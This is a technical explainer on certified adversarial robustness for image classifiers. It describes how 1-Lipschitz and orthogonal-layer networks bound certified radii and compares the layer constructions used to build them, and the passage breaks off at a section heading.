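# The accuracy gap of 1-Lipschitz and orthogonal-layer networks on image classification

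## What does a 1-Lipschitz network guarantee?

A 1-Lipschitz network is a neural network whose output cannot change by more than its input does. An image classifier takes a picture's pixel values, computes a score for each class, such as cat or truck, and predicts the class with the highest score. In a 1-Lipschitz network, a small change to the pixels can shift the scores only a little, so the gap between the highest and second-highest scores determines a distance within which no change to the picture, accidental or malicious, can alter the prediction. Computing that distance takes one run of the network. Ordinary networks have no comparable guarantee, and changes too small to see can make them misclassify a picture. However, 1-Lipschitz networks get more pictures wrong than ordinary ones, and the guarantee covers only some of the pictures they get right.

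### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, described the failure that 1-Lipschitz networks are meant to prevent. They took a picture that a trained network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network choose a particular wrong class. They measured each change by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. An exact search is hard, so they used an approximate one, which succeeded on every picture they tried in every network they studied. With AlexNet, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, they produced pictures that look unaltered to a person but that the network labels "ostrich". They called such pictures adversarial examples.

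Random noise does far less damage than changes aimed at the classifier. On images of handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 (on pixels that run from 0 to 1) left the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Aimed changes about a sixteenth of that size brought its accuracy to zero. Robustness therefore depends on the worst direction in which an image can change, and testing on typical disturbances does not find that direction.

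Szegedy and colleagues offered a partial explanation. Each layer of a deep network can amplify a change that reaches it. They computed an upper limit on this amplification for each of AlexNet's eight main layers, and the limits ranged from 2.75 in the first layer to 11 in the fifth. Multiplied together, they give a limit of about 790,000 for the network, even without its normalization layers. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) applied another method to pretrained networks and computed limits of about 2,500 for AlexNet and 9.7 × 10¹² for the deeper GoogLeNet. The largest amplification found among sampled inputs was below 0.05 for both. The true worst case lies between the sampled value and the computed limit, which are fourteen orders of magnitude apart for GoogLeNet.

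Szegedy and colleagues noted that a large limit does not imply that adversarial examples exist, but a small one rules them out. Research on 1-Lipschitz networks therefore aims to make the limit small by construction, before training begins.

### The Lipschitz constant and the multiplication rule

The amplification factor has a standard name, after the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, who wrote down the condition in 1864. The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L for which

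‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′, where ‖·‖ is Euclidean length. If L is 3, two pictures that lie 0.1 apart cannot give outputs more than 0.3 apart.

A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a fixed vector. The added vector cancels when one output is subtracted from another, so the layer's Lipschitz constant depends only on W. The singular values of W are the factors by which it stretches inputs along a set of perpendicular directions. The largest, called the spectral norm, is the layer's Lipschitz constant. A convolution, which slides a small filter across the image, is also linear, so its Lipschitz constant is its spectral norm too. Activations are simple nonlinear functions between the linear layers. The most common is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It never moves two numbers further apart, so its Lipschitz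 constant is 1.

Constants multiply along a chain. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give the short proof. Let f have constant L₁ and let g, which receives the output of f, have constant L₂. Then

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(x′))‖ ≤ L₂ · ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · L₁ · ‖x − x′‖,

and the chain as a whole has a constant of at most L₁ · L₂. Ten layers with constant 2 can amplify a change up to 1,024 times, while ten layers with constant 1 cannot amplify it at all. This suggests a recipe: give every layer a form in which its constant cannot exceed 1, and the whole network is 1-Lipschitz whatever weights the training arrives at. Many designs use orthogonal layers for this, linear layers that preserve the length of every input.

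The product of the layers' constants is only an upper bound, because consecutive layers may stretch different directions the most. For example, if one layer doubles horizontal distances and halves vertical ones, and the next does the reverse, each has constant 2 and the product is 4, but together they leave every distance unchanged. Li, Haque and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*, warn that the bound is likely to be very loose for modern networks, which have many layers.

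### From margin to certified radius

The guarantee for a single picture, called a certificate, follows from the network's Lipschitz constant and its class scores. Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network classifies the picture correctly. The margin M is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class.

Now suppose that somebody changes the picture by a vector of length r. Because the network is 1-Lipschitz, the whole vector of scores moves by at most r. For the prediction to flip, some rival class has to catch up with the correct one, so the difference between the two scores has to shrink by at least M. A first guess is that it could shrink by 2r, with the correct score falling by r and the rival's rising by r. But the two movements draw on one budget: if the correct score changes by a and the rival's by b, then a² + b² ≤ r². The most damaging way to spend the budget is to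 split it evenly, lowering one score by r/√2 and raising the other by r/√2, which closes the difference by √2 · r in total. (Formally this is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, applied to a vector with one entry 1, one entry −1 and zeros elsewhere, whose length is √2.) The difference of two scores in a 1-Lipschitz network is therefore √2-Lipschitz, and the prediction cannot change as long as √2 · r is smaller than M. This gives the certified radius:

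R = M / √2.

If the network's constant is at most another known number L, the radius is M / (√2 · L). Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) stated the result in this form in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. Li and colleagues proved it for a family of distance measures indexed by p, where √2 becomes 2^((p−1)/p) and p = 2 gives Euclidean distance. As p grows, the factor approaches 2, its value when distance is the largest change to any one pixel value. A certificate therefore holds for one distance measure. For example, a picture shifted sideways by a few pixels can look the same to a person and still lie far outside the Euclidean radius.

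Suppose a network gives a picture of a cat the score 2.0 for "cat" and 1.5 for the next best class. The margin is 0.5 and the certified radius is 0.5/1.414, or 0.354. Papers report results at a few standard radii, written as fractions of 255 because each colour value in a digital image is a whole number from 0 to 255.

| Standard radius | As a decimal | Margin needed | Does a margin of 0.5 suffice? |
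|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 0.141 | 0.200 | yes |
| 72/255 | 0.282 | 0.399 | yes |
| 108/255 | 0.424 | 0.599 | no |

These distances are small. CIFAR-10, the most common test set in this work, consists of colour pictures of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, so each picture has 3,072 colour values. A change of length 36/255 could alter one value by 36 levels, or every value by about two thirds of a level. A change of length 108/255, spread evenly, alters every value by about two levels. On ImageNet, some papers also report a radius of 1, which requires a margin of 1.414.

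The certificate takes almost no extra computation, because the network already produces the scores it is based on. For an ordinary ReLU network, deciding exactly whether any change to the input within a given distance flips the prediction is NP-complete, which makes it infeasible for networks of useful size, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in their tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*. Randomized smoothing, the main alternative, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote, so it needs many forward passes and its certificate holds only with high probability.

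### Why a large margin alone proves nothing

In an unconstrained network, a large lead in the scores can vanish after a small change to the picture. Brau and colleagues plot an example, following the margin of two classifiers as one CIFAR-10 picture moves away from its original. The first, a standard unconstrained ResNet-56, has a margin of 10.2 on the original picture, which falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The second is a 1-Lipschitz network with a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same picture. By the formula above, its margin must be about 0.34, a thirtieth of the ResNet's, yet its prediction provably holds at more than three times the distance at which the ResNet's margin reaches zero.

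The two margins can't be compared directly. The ResNet's margin falls at an average rate of about 146 per unit of distance, while the margin of a 1-Lipschitz network can never fall faster than 1.414. Applying the formula to the ResNet as if its constant were 1 would give a radius of 7.2, about a hundred times too large. These figures are for one picture that Brau and colleagues use as an illustration, but the reason for the mismatch is general. Multiplying the weights of a network's last layer by 100, along with any constants it adds, makes every margin 100 times larger without changing any prediction.

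The number 1 is not special, because dividing an ordinary network's scores by a valid upper bound on its Lipschitz constant gives a 1-Lipschitz function with the same predictions. For AlexNet that would mean dividing by hundreds of thousands, or by thousands on the more favourable estimate, and the certified radii would shrink to almost nothing. Part of the shrinkage occurs because multiplying the layers' constants gives a loose bound, which Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated to be about 40 times too large for one small unregularized network. But even the exact constant could not give the ResNet in the example a certified radius above 0.07, because its prediction changes within that distance. A useful certificate requires a network trained from the start to separate the classes widely while keeping its Lipschitz constant small.

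### Certified, clean and empirical robust accuracy

A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. When the right answer is unknown, the calculation uses the highest score minus the second highest, which equals the margin whenever the prediction is right. If the picture with the scores 2.0 and 1.5 shows a dog, and "dog" is the class in second place, the calculation still gives 0.354, and the network keeps its wrong prediction for every picture within that distance. In the extreme case, a classifier that answers "cat" to everything has an infinite certified radius, because no change to a picture can alter its prediction, yet it is right on only one in ten CIFAR-10 pictures. Tsuzuku and colleagues note that training that requires extremely large radii pushes a network towards such a constant function.

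Researchers therefore measure correctness and stability together. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy at a given radius, abbreviated as CRA or VRA, is the share that it classifies correctly with a certified radius at least that large. The ideal measure is true robust accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly and would still classify correctly after any change within the radius. Nobody can compute this for a network of realistic size, but certified accuracy is a lower bound on it.

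Attacks give an upper limit on robust accuracy. Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under the attacks tried. Suppose a network gets 80 of 100 images right, 60 of them have a certificate at the chosen radius, and attacks within that radius succeed on 12 of the remaining 20. The true robust accuracy then lies between 60% and 68%, with eight images undecided. A better attack could lower the upper figure, and the field's history gives good reason to expect one. Tsuzuku and colleagues cite a study by Athalye and others that examined the defences accepted by a leading machine-learning conference for 2018, soon after the acceptances were announced, and found that many gave inadequate protection. Adversarial training, the best-known defence without certificates, trains a network on images that an attack has already altered. It may well produce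 a network that is hard to fool, but the evidence for that is always limited to the failure of the particular attacks tried.

### The two gaps

1-Lipschitz networks have lower clean accuracy than unconstrained networks, meaning that they classify fewer of the same test images correctly. They also certify only some of the images they classify correctly. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports clean and certified accuracy for a large 1-Lipschitz network trained on CIFAR-10 without additional images. The network's clean accuracy is 85.0%, and its certified accuracy is 73.2% at a radius of 36/255, 58.8% at 72/255 and 43.3% at 108/255. At 108/255, almost half of its correct predictions therefore have no certificate. An attacker may be able to overturn some of these predictions, while others may be safe but uncertified because the certificate is too cautious. The accuracy figures alone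 cannot separate the two cases.

The two gaps are also linked. In the same comparison, an older 1-Lipschitz network, AOL Large, has a clean accuracy of 71.6%, more than thirteen points below the newer network's. But at 108/255, the largest radius, its certified accuracy is 49.0%, compared with 43.3% for the newer network.

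## How are layers built so that they cannot amplify a change in the input?

ReLU and other common activations never increase the distance between two inputs, so the hard part of building a 1-Lipschitz network is constraining the linear layers, whose weights change at every training step. Researchers have tried penalizing the weights, rescaling them, computing them from formulas that always give an orthogonal layer, and building the activation into the layer. Others leave the weights unconstrained and measure the Lipschitz bound during training. LipNeXt uses an optimizer that keeps the weight matrices orthogonal at every step.

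### Penalizing weights that are not orthogonal

A square matrix W preserves the length of every vector exactly when WᵀW = I. Here Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it was. Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, therefore added a penalty on the difference between the two sides:

R(W) = (β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

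where β sets the strength of the penalty and the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries. Minimizing this fully after every training step would take too long, and it could drag the weights far from where the training step had just put them. Cisse and colleagues took one small step instead:

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

The step turns each singular value σ into σ + βσ(1 − σ²), which raises values below 1 and lowers values moderately above 1. In large layers, applying the step to a random selection of rows could save time.

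Training on the classification loss keeps moving the weights away from orthogonality, and a single corrective step does not fully restore it. The singular values therefore end up near 1, and some may be above it. Anyone using such a network to certify an image must first measure every layer's spectral norm after training. The other constructions avoid this by building the constraint into the layer.

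### Dividing by the spectral norm

The simplest way to bring a layer's constant to 1 is to divide its weights by their spectral norm. Miyato and others introduced this method, spectral normalization, in 2018 for networks that generate images. The training program has to recompute the norm at every step, and a full singular value decomposition would be slow, so it uses power iteration. It multiplies a vector v by W and then by Wᵀ, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each round multiplies the part of v along each singular direction by the square of its singular value, so the direction with the largest singular value soon dominates, and the length of Wv approaches the spectral norm. The weights change little between training steps, so the program can start from the previous v. Li and colleagues used ten rounds per step. The estimate approaches the true norm from below, so stopping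 too early leaves the layer's constant slightly above 1.

For example, the matrix W with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) stretches vectors along (1, 1) by √45, or 6.71, and vectors along (1, −1) by √5, or 2.24. These factors are its singular values. Dividing every entry by 6.71 gives a matrix with rows (0.447, 0) and (0.596, 0.745), whose singular values are 1 and 0.333.

AOL, short for almost-orthogonal Lipschitz layer, replaces the single divisor with one for each column. Prach and Lampert proposed it in 2022. Training adjusts a free matrix θ, and the layer uses

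AOL(θ) = θD^(−1/2),

where D is a diagonal matrix whose i-th entry is the sum of the absolute values in row i of θᵀθ. This sum is large if column i of θ is long or overlaps strongly with other columns. The result can never have a spectral norm above 1. In each row of D − θᵀθ, the diagonal entry is at least as large as the other entries' absolute values combined, which for a symmetric matrix rules out negative eigenvalues. It follows that θᵀθ nowhere exceeds D, and the division therefore brings all singular values down to 1 or less.

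In the example, WᵀW has the rows (25, 20) and (20, 25). Both sum to 45, so AOL divides both columns by √45 and gives the same matrix as spectral normalization. The two methods differ when the columns are perpendicular. For the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), AOL returns the identity, which is orthogonal, while spectral normalization leaves a singular value of 0.5. AOL needs one matrix product and no iteration, and the bound holds throughout training.

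### Why a spectral norm of 1 is not enough

A layer with a spectral norm of 1 preserves distances in the direction it stretches most, but it may shrink its input in every other direction, and the shrinkage accumulates across layers. Suppose the differences between pictures of cats and pictures of dogs typically lie in directions that each layer multiplies by 0.9. After 20 layers, 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of the original distance remains. The certificate must still be computed with a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the margins and certified radii are about eight times smaller than the constraint permits. Later layers cannot make up the loss by amplifying the signal, as they could in an ordinary network, because their constants are also at most 1.

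The same problem affects training, which adjusts the weights by passing a gradient, the direction in which the loss grows fastest, backwards through the layers. Each linear layer multiplies the gradient by Wᵀ, which has the same singular values as W. Each layer can therefore shorten the gradient but never lengthen it, so the early layers receive a weak gradient. Li and colleagues call this gradient norm attenuation, and they credit *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) with identifying it as the main obstacle to building a Lipschitz network layer by layer.

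Training does not always raise the small singular values, even when doing so would improve the objective. Li and colleagues constructed a small problem that shows this. The task is to maximize 2a + b, where a and b are the diagonal entries of a matrix whose spectral norm may not exceed 1. The best answer is a = b = 1. However, each gradient step adds twice as much to a as to b, and the rescaling then divides both by the larger one, so the process settles at a = 1 and b = 0.5.

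Trained networks showed a similar pattern. Li and colleagues compared the singular values of one convolutional layer before and after training on CIFAR-10. Under spectral normalization, many of the values had fallen to 0, so the layer was erasing those directions of its input. They also trained networks to estimate the Wasserstein distance between real and generated photographs, which is the largest difference in average score that any 1-Lipschitz function can produce between the two sets. Every 1-Lipschitz network therefore gives a lower bound on the distance, and a higher estimate means that the network uses more of the range of functions the constraint allows. With the same architecture and activation, spectral normalization reached 7.39 and BCOP, an orthogonal construction, reached 9.91.

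These results are the main argument for orthogonal layers, in which every singular value is 1. A product of orthogonal matrices also has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, so multiplying the layers' constants gives the exact constant for the linear part of the network. The activation must also preserve lengths. ReLU does not, because it zeroes negative values, so these networks usually sort values instead.

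A layer with fewer outputs than inputs must discard some directions, so it cannot preserve the length of every input vector. Designers make the rows of such a layer perpendicular and of length 1, so that it preserves the length of every gradient passed back through it. The certificate does not depend on orthogonality, so AOL layers, which are only approximately orthogonal, give equally valid certificates.

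### Orthogonalizing a matrix

Björck and Bowie published an iterative method in 1971 that finds the orthogonal matrix closest to a given one. Its simplest form repeats the step

A ← A(I + ½(I − AᵀA)).

Brau and colleagues point out that the Björck step is the Parseval update with β = ½. Parseval networks take one smaller step after each change to the weights. A Björck layer instead repeats the full step until the matrix is orthogonal, then multiplies the input by it.

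Each step turns a singular value σ into σ(3 − σ²)/2. In the example, the larger singular value is 1 after rescaling and stays there. The smaller one goes from 0.333 to 0.481, 0.666, 0.852, 0.969 and 0.9985 in five steps, and after a sixth step it differs from 1 by about three millionths. The result is a rotation by about 27 degrees.

| Matrix | First row | Second row | Singular values |
|---|---|---|---|
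| Original | (3, 0) | (4, 5) | 6.71 and 2.24 |
| Divided by its spectral norm | (0.447, 0) | (0.596, 0.745) | 1 and 0.333 |
| Orthogonalized | (0.894, −0.447) | (0.447, 0.894) | 1 and 1 |

The rescaling has to come first, because otherwise the first step would turn 6.71 into −141 and the process would diverge. Anil and colleagues note that dividing by the spectral norm guarantees convergence and speeds it up. They also found that a few iterations are enough for most of the training if the number increases towards the end. Li and colleagues used 20 iterations. In *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025), Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues found that 12 were enough. The iterations add computation only during training, because the finished matrix replaces the free parameters once training ends.

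Several other formulas turn a free matrix θ into an orthogonal one. Each has given rise to a type of convolutional layer.

| Layer | Orthogonal matrix |
|---|---|
| Cayley | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, with A = θ − θᵀ |
| SOC | I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + …, with A = θ − θᵀ |
| LOT | θ(θᵀθ)^(−1/2) |
| BRO | I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ |

The Cayley transform starts from a skew-symmetric matrix A, one that changes sign when its rows and columns swap places. For every vector x, Ax is perpendicular to x, so x + Ax and x − Ax have the same length by Pythagoras. The Cayley matrix maps the first to the second and therefore preserves length. Its formula requires a matrix inverse.

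Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC) uses the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix A, which is a matrix whose transpose is −A. The transpose of exp(A) is therefore exp(−A), which is also its inverse, so exp(A) is orthogonal. In practice, the program sums a finite number of terms of the exponential's infinite series, so the result is only approximately orthogonal.

LOT (layer-wise orthogonal training) uses a closed-form expression for the matrix that Björck's iteration approaches. In the example, it gives the same rotation. BRO (block reflector orthogonal layer) reverses the part of each vector that lies in the space spanned by the columns of θ and leaves the rest unchanged. This is a reflection, so it preserves length. The matrix θ must have fewer columns than rows, because every invertible square θ gives −I. Having fewer columns also makes the matrix to be inverted smaller.

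The choice of formula affects speed and precision. Boissin and colleagues trained one network several times, changing only the orthogonalization routine. A routine based on the Cholesky decomposition, a way of factoring θᵀθ into triangular matrices, ran much faster than Björck's but gave lower accuracy. With the same computing time, the two gave about equal accuracy. The Cholesky routine also failed the precision tests that the others passed, and needed a tolerance of 0.05 instead of the usual 0.0001.

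### Why convolutions are harder than matrices

A convolution is a linear map, so it can be written as a matrix, but that matrix is far too large to orthogonalize directly. A 3 × 3 convolution with 64 input and 64 output channels (the separate values that a network keeps for each pixel position) has 36,864 weights, but on a 32 × 32 image its matrix has 65,536 rows and 65,536 columns. Orthogonalizing the matrix would also generally destroy the pattern that makes it a convolution with a small filter.

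The 36,864 weights can also be arranged as a much smaller matrix, with 64 rows, one for each output channel, and 576 columns. Normalizing this matrix is easier, but it does not stop the convolution from stretching its input. The matrix computes each output pixel from a 3 × 3 patch of the input, so normalizing it guarantees only that the output at each position is no longer than the patch it came from. Because the patches overlap, each pixel belongs to nine of them. The squared lengths of all the patches therefore add up to nine times the squared length of the image, and the convolution can still stretch its input by a factor of up to 3.

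A convolution filter can amplify its input even when its weights are normalized. For example, a single-channel 3 × 3 filter with 1/3 in every position has Euclidean length 1 when written as a row of nine numbers, but it makes every pixel of a uniformly grey image three times as bright, because it adds nine equal values and divides by 3. The usual correction is to divide a k × k kernel by k. Cisse and colleagues had derived the one-dimensional version, which divides by the square root of the filter's width. Dividing the example filter by 3 gives 1/9 in each position, which is an ordinary average with a gain of 1. However, a filter with 1 in the centre and zeros elsewhere already has a gain of 1, since it copies the image exactly, and the same division reduces its gain to 1/3. The corrected bound therefore holds for every filter, but for some 3 × 3 filters it is three times larger than necessary.

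Li and colleagues tested this method with orthogonalized reshaped kernels, and training again pushed many of the convolution's singular values towards 0. The method gave a Wasserstein estimate of 8.95, between those of spectral normalization and BCOP.

Ordinary convolutions pad the edges of the image with zeros, but Li and colleagues gave an informal proof that an orthogonal convolution padded this way can only have a filter one pixel wide. They instead let the image wrap around, so a filter at the right edge also covers pixels from the left edge.

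### Assembling a kernel from small orthogonal pieces

BCOP, the block convolution orthogonal parameterization of Li and colleagues, avoids the large matrix by combining small convolutions that are already orthogonal. The basic convolution has a two-pixel kernel, [P, I − P]. The matrix P projects each pixel's vector of channel values onto a subspace, and I − P projects it onto everything perpendicular to that subspace. The convolution leaves the first part of each vector in place and shifts the second part by one pixel. The parts that meet at a pixel are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up, and the total length of the image stays the same.

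To build a k × k kernel, the algorithm proceeds in four steps:

1. It orthogonalizes one free matrix H, which mixes the channels at each pixel.
2. For each two-pixel piece, it takes a free matrix with half as many columns as there are channels, orthogonalizes it with Björck's method to get R, and sets P = RRᵀ.
3. It makes k − 1 vertical and k − 1 horizontal pieces in this way.
4. It merges all of them with H into one kernel.

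A 3 × 3 kernel thus needs five orthogonalized matrices. BCOP merges them into the kernel before applying it to any image, so the merging time does not depend on the image size, and the finished layer is a standard convolution. On the larger of the two convolutional networks that Li and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, one training step took 0.138 seconds with BCOP and 0.041 seconds without any constraint. Spectral normalization, which bounds a layer without making it exactly orthogonal, took 0.113 seconds, so exact orthogonality added little time.

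BCOP is limited because the set of orthogonal convolutions is disconnected, and gradient training, which moves in small steps, cannot cross from one piece of the set to another. For one-dimensional filters of width 3 with 64 channels, Li and colleagues counted 258 separate pieces. They also proved that a single piece with twice as many channels contains everything the construction can represent with the original number, but doubling the channels requires four times as many parameters. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions*, list this problem among BCOP's drawbacks, along with its ability to represent only some of the two-dimensional orthogonal convolutions. They also object that small errors in the matrices P carry over into the kernel, and that BCOP does not bound the resulting error.

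### Working with frequencies, and the exponential

The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves of different frequencies. A convolution with wrapped edges then acts on each frequency separately, multiplying the channel values at that frequency by a small matrix of complex numbers. With 64 channels, each matrix is 64 × 64. The transform preserves lengths when suitably scaled, so the convolution is orthogonal exactly when every one of these matrices preserves lengths.

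In *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, Trockman and Kolter (2021) applied the Cayley formula at each frequency and proved that the result is a real, orthogonal convolution when the numbers of input and output channels are equal. LOT and BRO also work at each frequency, each with its own formula.

These methods have to process every frequency, and an image has as many frequencies as pixels, which is 1,024 for a CIFAR image and 50,176 for a typical 224 × 224 ImageNet image. Transforming the orthogonal matrices back into a kernel would generally produce one as large as the image, and applying it directly would be prohibitively slow. The layer therefore transforms its input into frequencies, multiplies by the matrices, and transforms the result back, both during training and in use. Storing the matrices after training avoids recomputing them, but each layer still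 needs both transforms.

SOC works on the pixels and needs no Fourier transform. It builds a skew-symmetric kernel A and applies the exponential series directly to the input, adding the input itself, the result of applying A once, half the result of applying A twice, and so on. Each term requires another convolution for every image, even after training. Boissin and colleagues showed that a program can instead combine the terms into a single kernel, computed once. This kernel is larger than A, and standard software is slow with large kernels, so the speed gain is limited. The memory saving is greater, because training has to keep only one intermediate result per layer instead of one per term.

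### Strides, groups and dilation

Most of these constructions do not directly support some of the convolution variants that modern image networks rely on, such as convolution with stride 2, which shrinks the image by evaluating its filter only at every second pixel in each direction. The usual substitute moves each 2 × 2 block of pixels into four channels and then applies an ordinary convolution. This also shrinks the image, but it gives the layer four times as many input channels, and orthogonalization time grows with the cube of the number of channels. Boissin and colleagues put the slowdown at s⁶ for stride s, which is 64-fold for stride 2.

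AOC (adaptive orthogonal convolution) starts from the special case of the reshaped kernel in which the filter is exactly as wide as the stride. Each pixel then belongs to only one patch, so the factor of k disappears and orthogonalizing the reshaped matrix makes the convolution itself orthogonal. AOC places such a filter after a BCOP kernel and merges the two. For example, a 3 × 3 filter with stride 2 consists of a 2 × 2 BCOP kernel followed by a 2 × 2 reshaped kernel with stride 2. The number of channels between the two parts must be chosen so that both preserve the length of inputs or both preserve the length of gradients, because a mixture is generally not orthogonal.

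AOC can use any stride up to the width of the filter. It also supports these variants:

- **Groups.** A grouped convolution splits the channels into sets and processes each set separately. It is orthogonal exactly when the convolution of every group is. The BCOP part needs at least two channels per group.
- **Dilation.** A dilated convolution leaves gaps between the pixels that its filter covers. It amounts to the undilated convolution applied to several interleaved copies of the image at lower resolution, so it stays orthogonal provided that the wrapping at the edges takes the gaps into account.
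- **Transposed convolution.** This runs a strided convolution in reverse and enlarges the image. The transpose of an orthogonal convolution is again orthogonal.

Orthogonium, the open-source Python library that Boissin and colleagues released with the method, implements all of these and improved versions of several older layers. Its developers wrote 1,442 automated tests covering combinations of stride, dilation, filter size and number of channels, and checked the singular values to within 0.0001.

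Boissin and colleagues also measured the computing resources the constructions need in a ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer network, on images of 224 × 224 pixels. The figures are multiples of what the same network needs with ordinary convolutions. The batch size is the number of images processed together.

| Layer | Batch size | Training time | Training memory | Time in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOC | 128 | 1.75 | 1.15 | 1.06 |
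| BCOP | 128 | 2.85 | 1.84 | 1.25 |
| Cayley | 128 | 4.27 | 4.07 | 4.94 |
| SOC | 128 | 4.86 | 2.73 | 8.55 |
| AOC | 512 | 1.13 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| BCOP | 512 | 2.03 | 1.38 | 1.48 |

AOC's overhead falls as the batch grows because the program builds the kernel once per training step, regardless of the number of images. Cayley and SOC do extra work on every image, which explains their high overhead in use. Boissin and colleagues, who developed AOC, made this comparison, and images of this size are the least favourable case for Fourier methods. They say that other methods may do better on smaller datasets.

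### Residual layers that are 1-Lipschitz as a whole

A residual layer adds a computed correction to its input, giving x + f(x). Ordinary networks with dozens of layers depend on this design because it gives the signal a direct path through every layer. But if f has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the sum can have a constant of 2. Halving the output restores the bound, and Parseval networks generalize this by taking a weighted average of x and f(x). However, averaging shrinks the signal in every direction where the two branches differ, and an equal average is zero when f(x) = −x. Li and colleagues left residual connections out of their networks for this reason.

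The convex potential layer (CPL), which Meunier and others proposed in 2022, uses a correction that cannot push the layer's constant above 1. Brau and colleagues give its formula as

CPL(x) = x − (2/‖θ‖²) · θᵀσ(θx + b),

where σ is ReLU, b is a vector of constants and ‖θ‖ is the spectral norm of θ. To see why it works, compare two inputs that differ by d. ReLU changes each entry of θd by some factor between 0 and 1. Writing these factors into a diagonal matrix Λ, the outputs differ by

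(I − (2/‖θ‖²) · θᵀΛθ) d.

The matrix θᵀΛθ is symmetric, and its eigenvalues lie between 0 and ‖θ‖². The eigenvalues of the whole bracket therefore lie between −1 and 1, so the outputs differ by no more than the inputs. For a single-number input with θ = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes −|x|, whose slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. The layer therefore preserves the size of small differences away from zero, even though it contains a ReLU.

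SLL, the SDP-based Lipschitz layer of Araujo and others (SDP stands for semidefinite programming, a kind of optimization), replaces the single number ‖θ‖² with the diagonal matrix D from AOL:

SLL(x) = x − 2θD⁻¹σ(θᵀx + b).

The same argument shows that SLL is 1-Lipschitz. CPL needs power iteration to find ‖θ‖ during training, while SLL needs only the sums in D. Both apply θ and its transpose, so a convolutional version performs two convolutions per layer, in training and in use. The original SLL also must keep the image size and number of channels fixed. Boissin and colleagues removed this restriction by merging the layer with orthogonal convolutions before and after it.

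The Sandwich layer of Wang and Manchester (2023) puts the activation between two matrices and has no direct path from input to output. In the notation of Boissin and colleagues, it computes

√2 · AᵀΨσ(√2 · Ψ⁻¹Bx + b),

where Ψ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries that training adjusts. A and B are two parts of one matrix [A B], which a version of the Cayley transform gives perpendicular rows of length 1. For two inputs that differ by d, the factors Ψ and Ψ⁻¹ cancel and the outputs differ by 2AᵀΛBd. Taken separately, A and B have spectral norms of at most 1, which would allow a constant of 2. But they share the rows of one orthogonal matrix, so they cannot both stretch fully into the same direction between them, and the product stays within 1. The convolutional version inherits the cost of the Fourier transforms. Boissin and colleagues proposed computing the kernels with AOC to avoid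 it.

### Measuring the bound and training against it

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson introduced GloRo, short for globally robust, in 2021. During training, it estimates each layer's spectral norm by power iteration instead of forcing any layer to have a Lipschitz constant of 1. It then computes a bound Kᵢⱼ on how fast the score of class i can catch up with the score of the predicted class j as the input changes. Kᵢⱼ is the product of the norms of all layers but the last, multiplied by the length of the difference between the two classes' rows in the last weight matrix.

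The network then receives an additional output for "not certified". Its score is the highest value of yᵢ + εKᵢⱼ among the rival classes, where yᵢ is the score of class i and ε is the radius that the developer wants to certify. The term εKᵢⱼ is the most that rival i could gain on the predicted class j within that radius. For the earlier picture, with scores of 2.0 for "cat" and 1.5 for the runner-up in a 1-Lipschitz network, K is √2. At ε = 36/255, the additional output has a score of 1.7, so "cat" still wins and the picture is certified. At 108/255, the score is 2.1, and the picture counts as uncertified. The loss treats this output as one more wrong answer, so training can improve the result by raising the margin or by lowering the measured norms.

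LiResNet, which Hu, Zou and others developed from GloRo in 2023, makes the bound tight for residual layers. An ordinary residual layer computes x + f(x), where f contains an activation, and the available bound on its Lipschitz constant is 1 plus the constant of f. LiResNet instead computes x + Wx, where W is a convolution, and applies the activation after the sum. The block is then a single convolution with the matrix I + W, so power iteration can estimate its spectral norm directly. For example, if W = −½I, the block halves every input, so its Lipschitz constant is 0.5, but adding the constants of the two terms gives a bound of 1.5.

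Such a block can represent only what a plain convolution can, but it has an advantage in training. When the entries of W are small, the block is close to the identity, so signals and gradients pass through many layers at nearly full strength without any orthogonalization. After training, the block takes as much computation as an ordinary convolution, because the weights no longer change and the developer computes the bound only once. Power iteration must converge in that final computation, because an estimate that is too low would make every certified radius too large.

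## Do the permitted activations and filters limit what the network can represent?

Requiring every layer to be 1-Lipschitz excludes many networks that are 1-Lipschitz as a whole, such as one in which a layer doubles every distance and the next layer halves it. If the functions lost this way include the ones that separate image classes well, the permitted activations and filters cause the accuracy gap, and better ones could close it. Prach and Lampert (2023) argue in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* that current designs do have such a shortcoming. They cite a proof that 1-Lipschitz neural networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, so for these functions any loss must come from constraining each layer separately.

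### Why ReLU fails in a plain network

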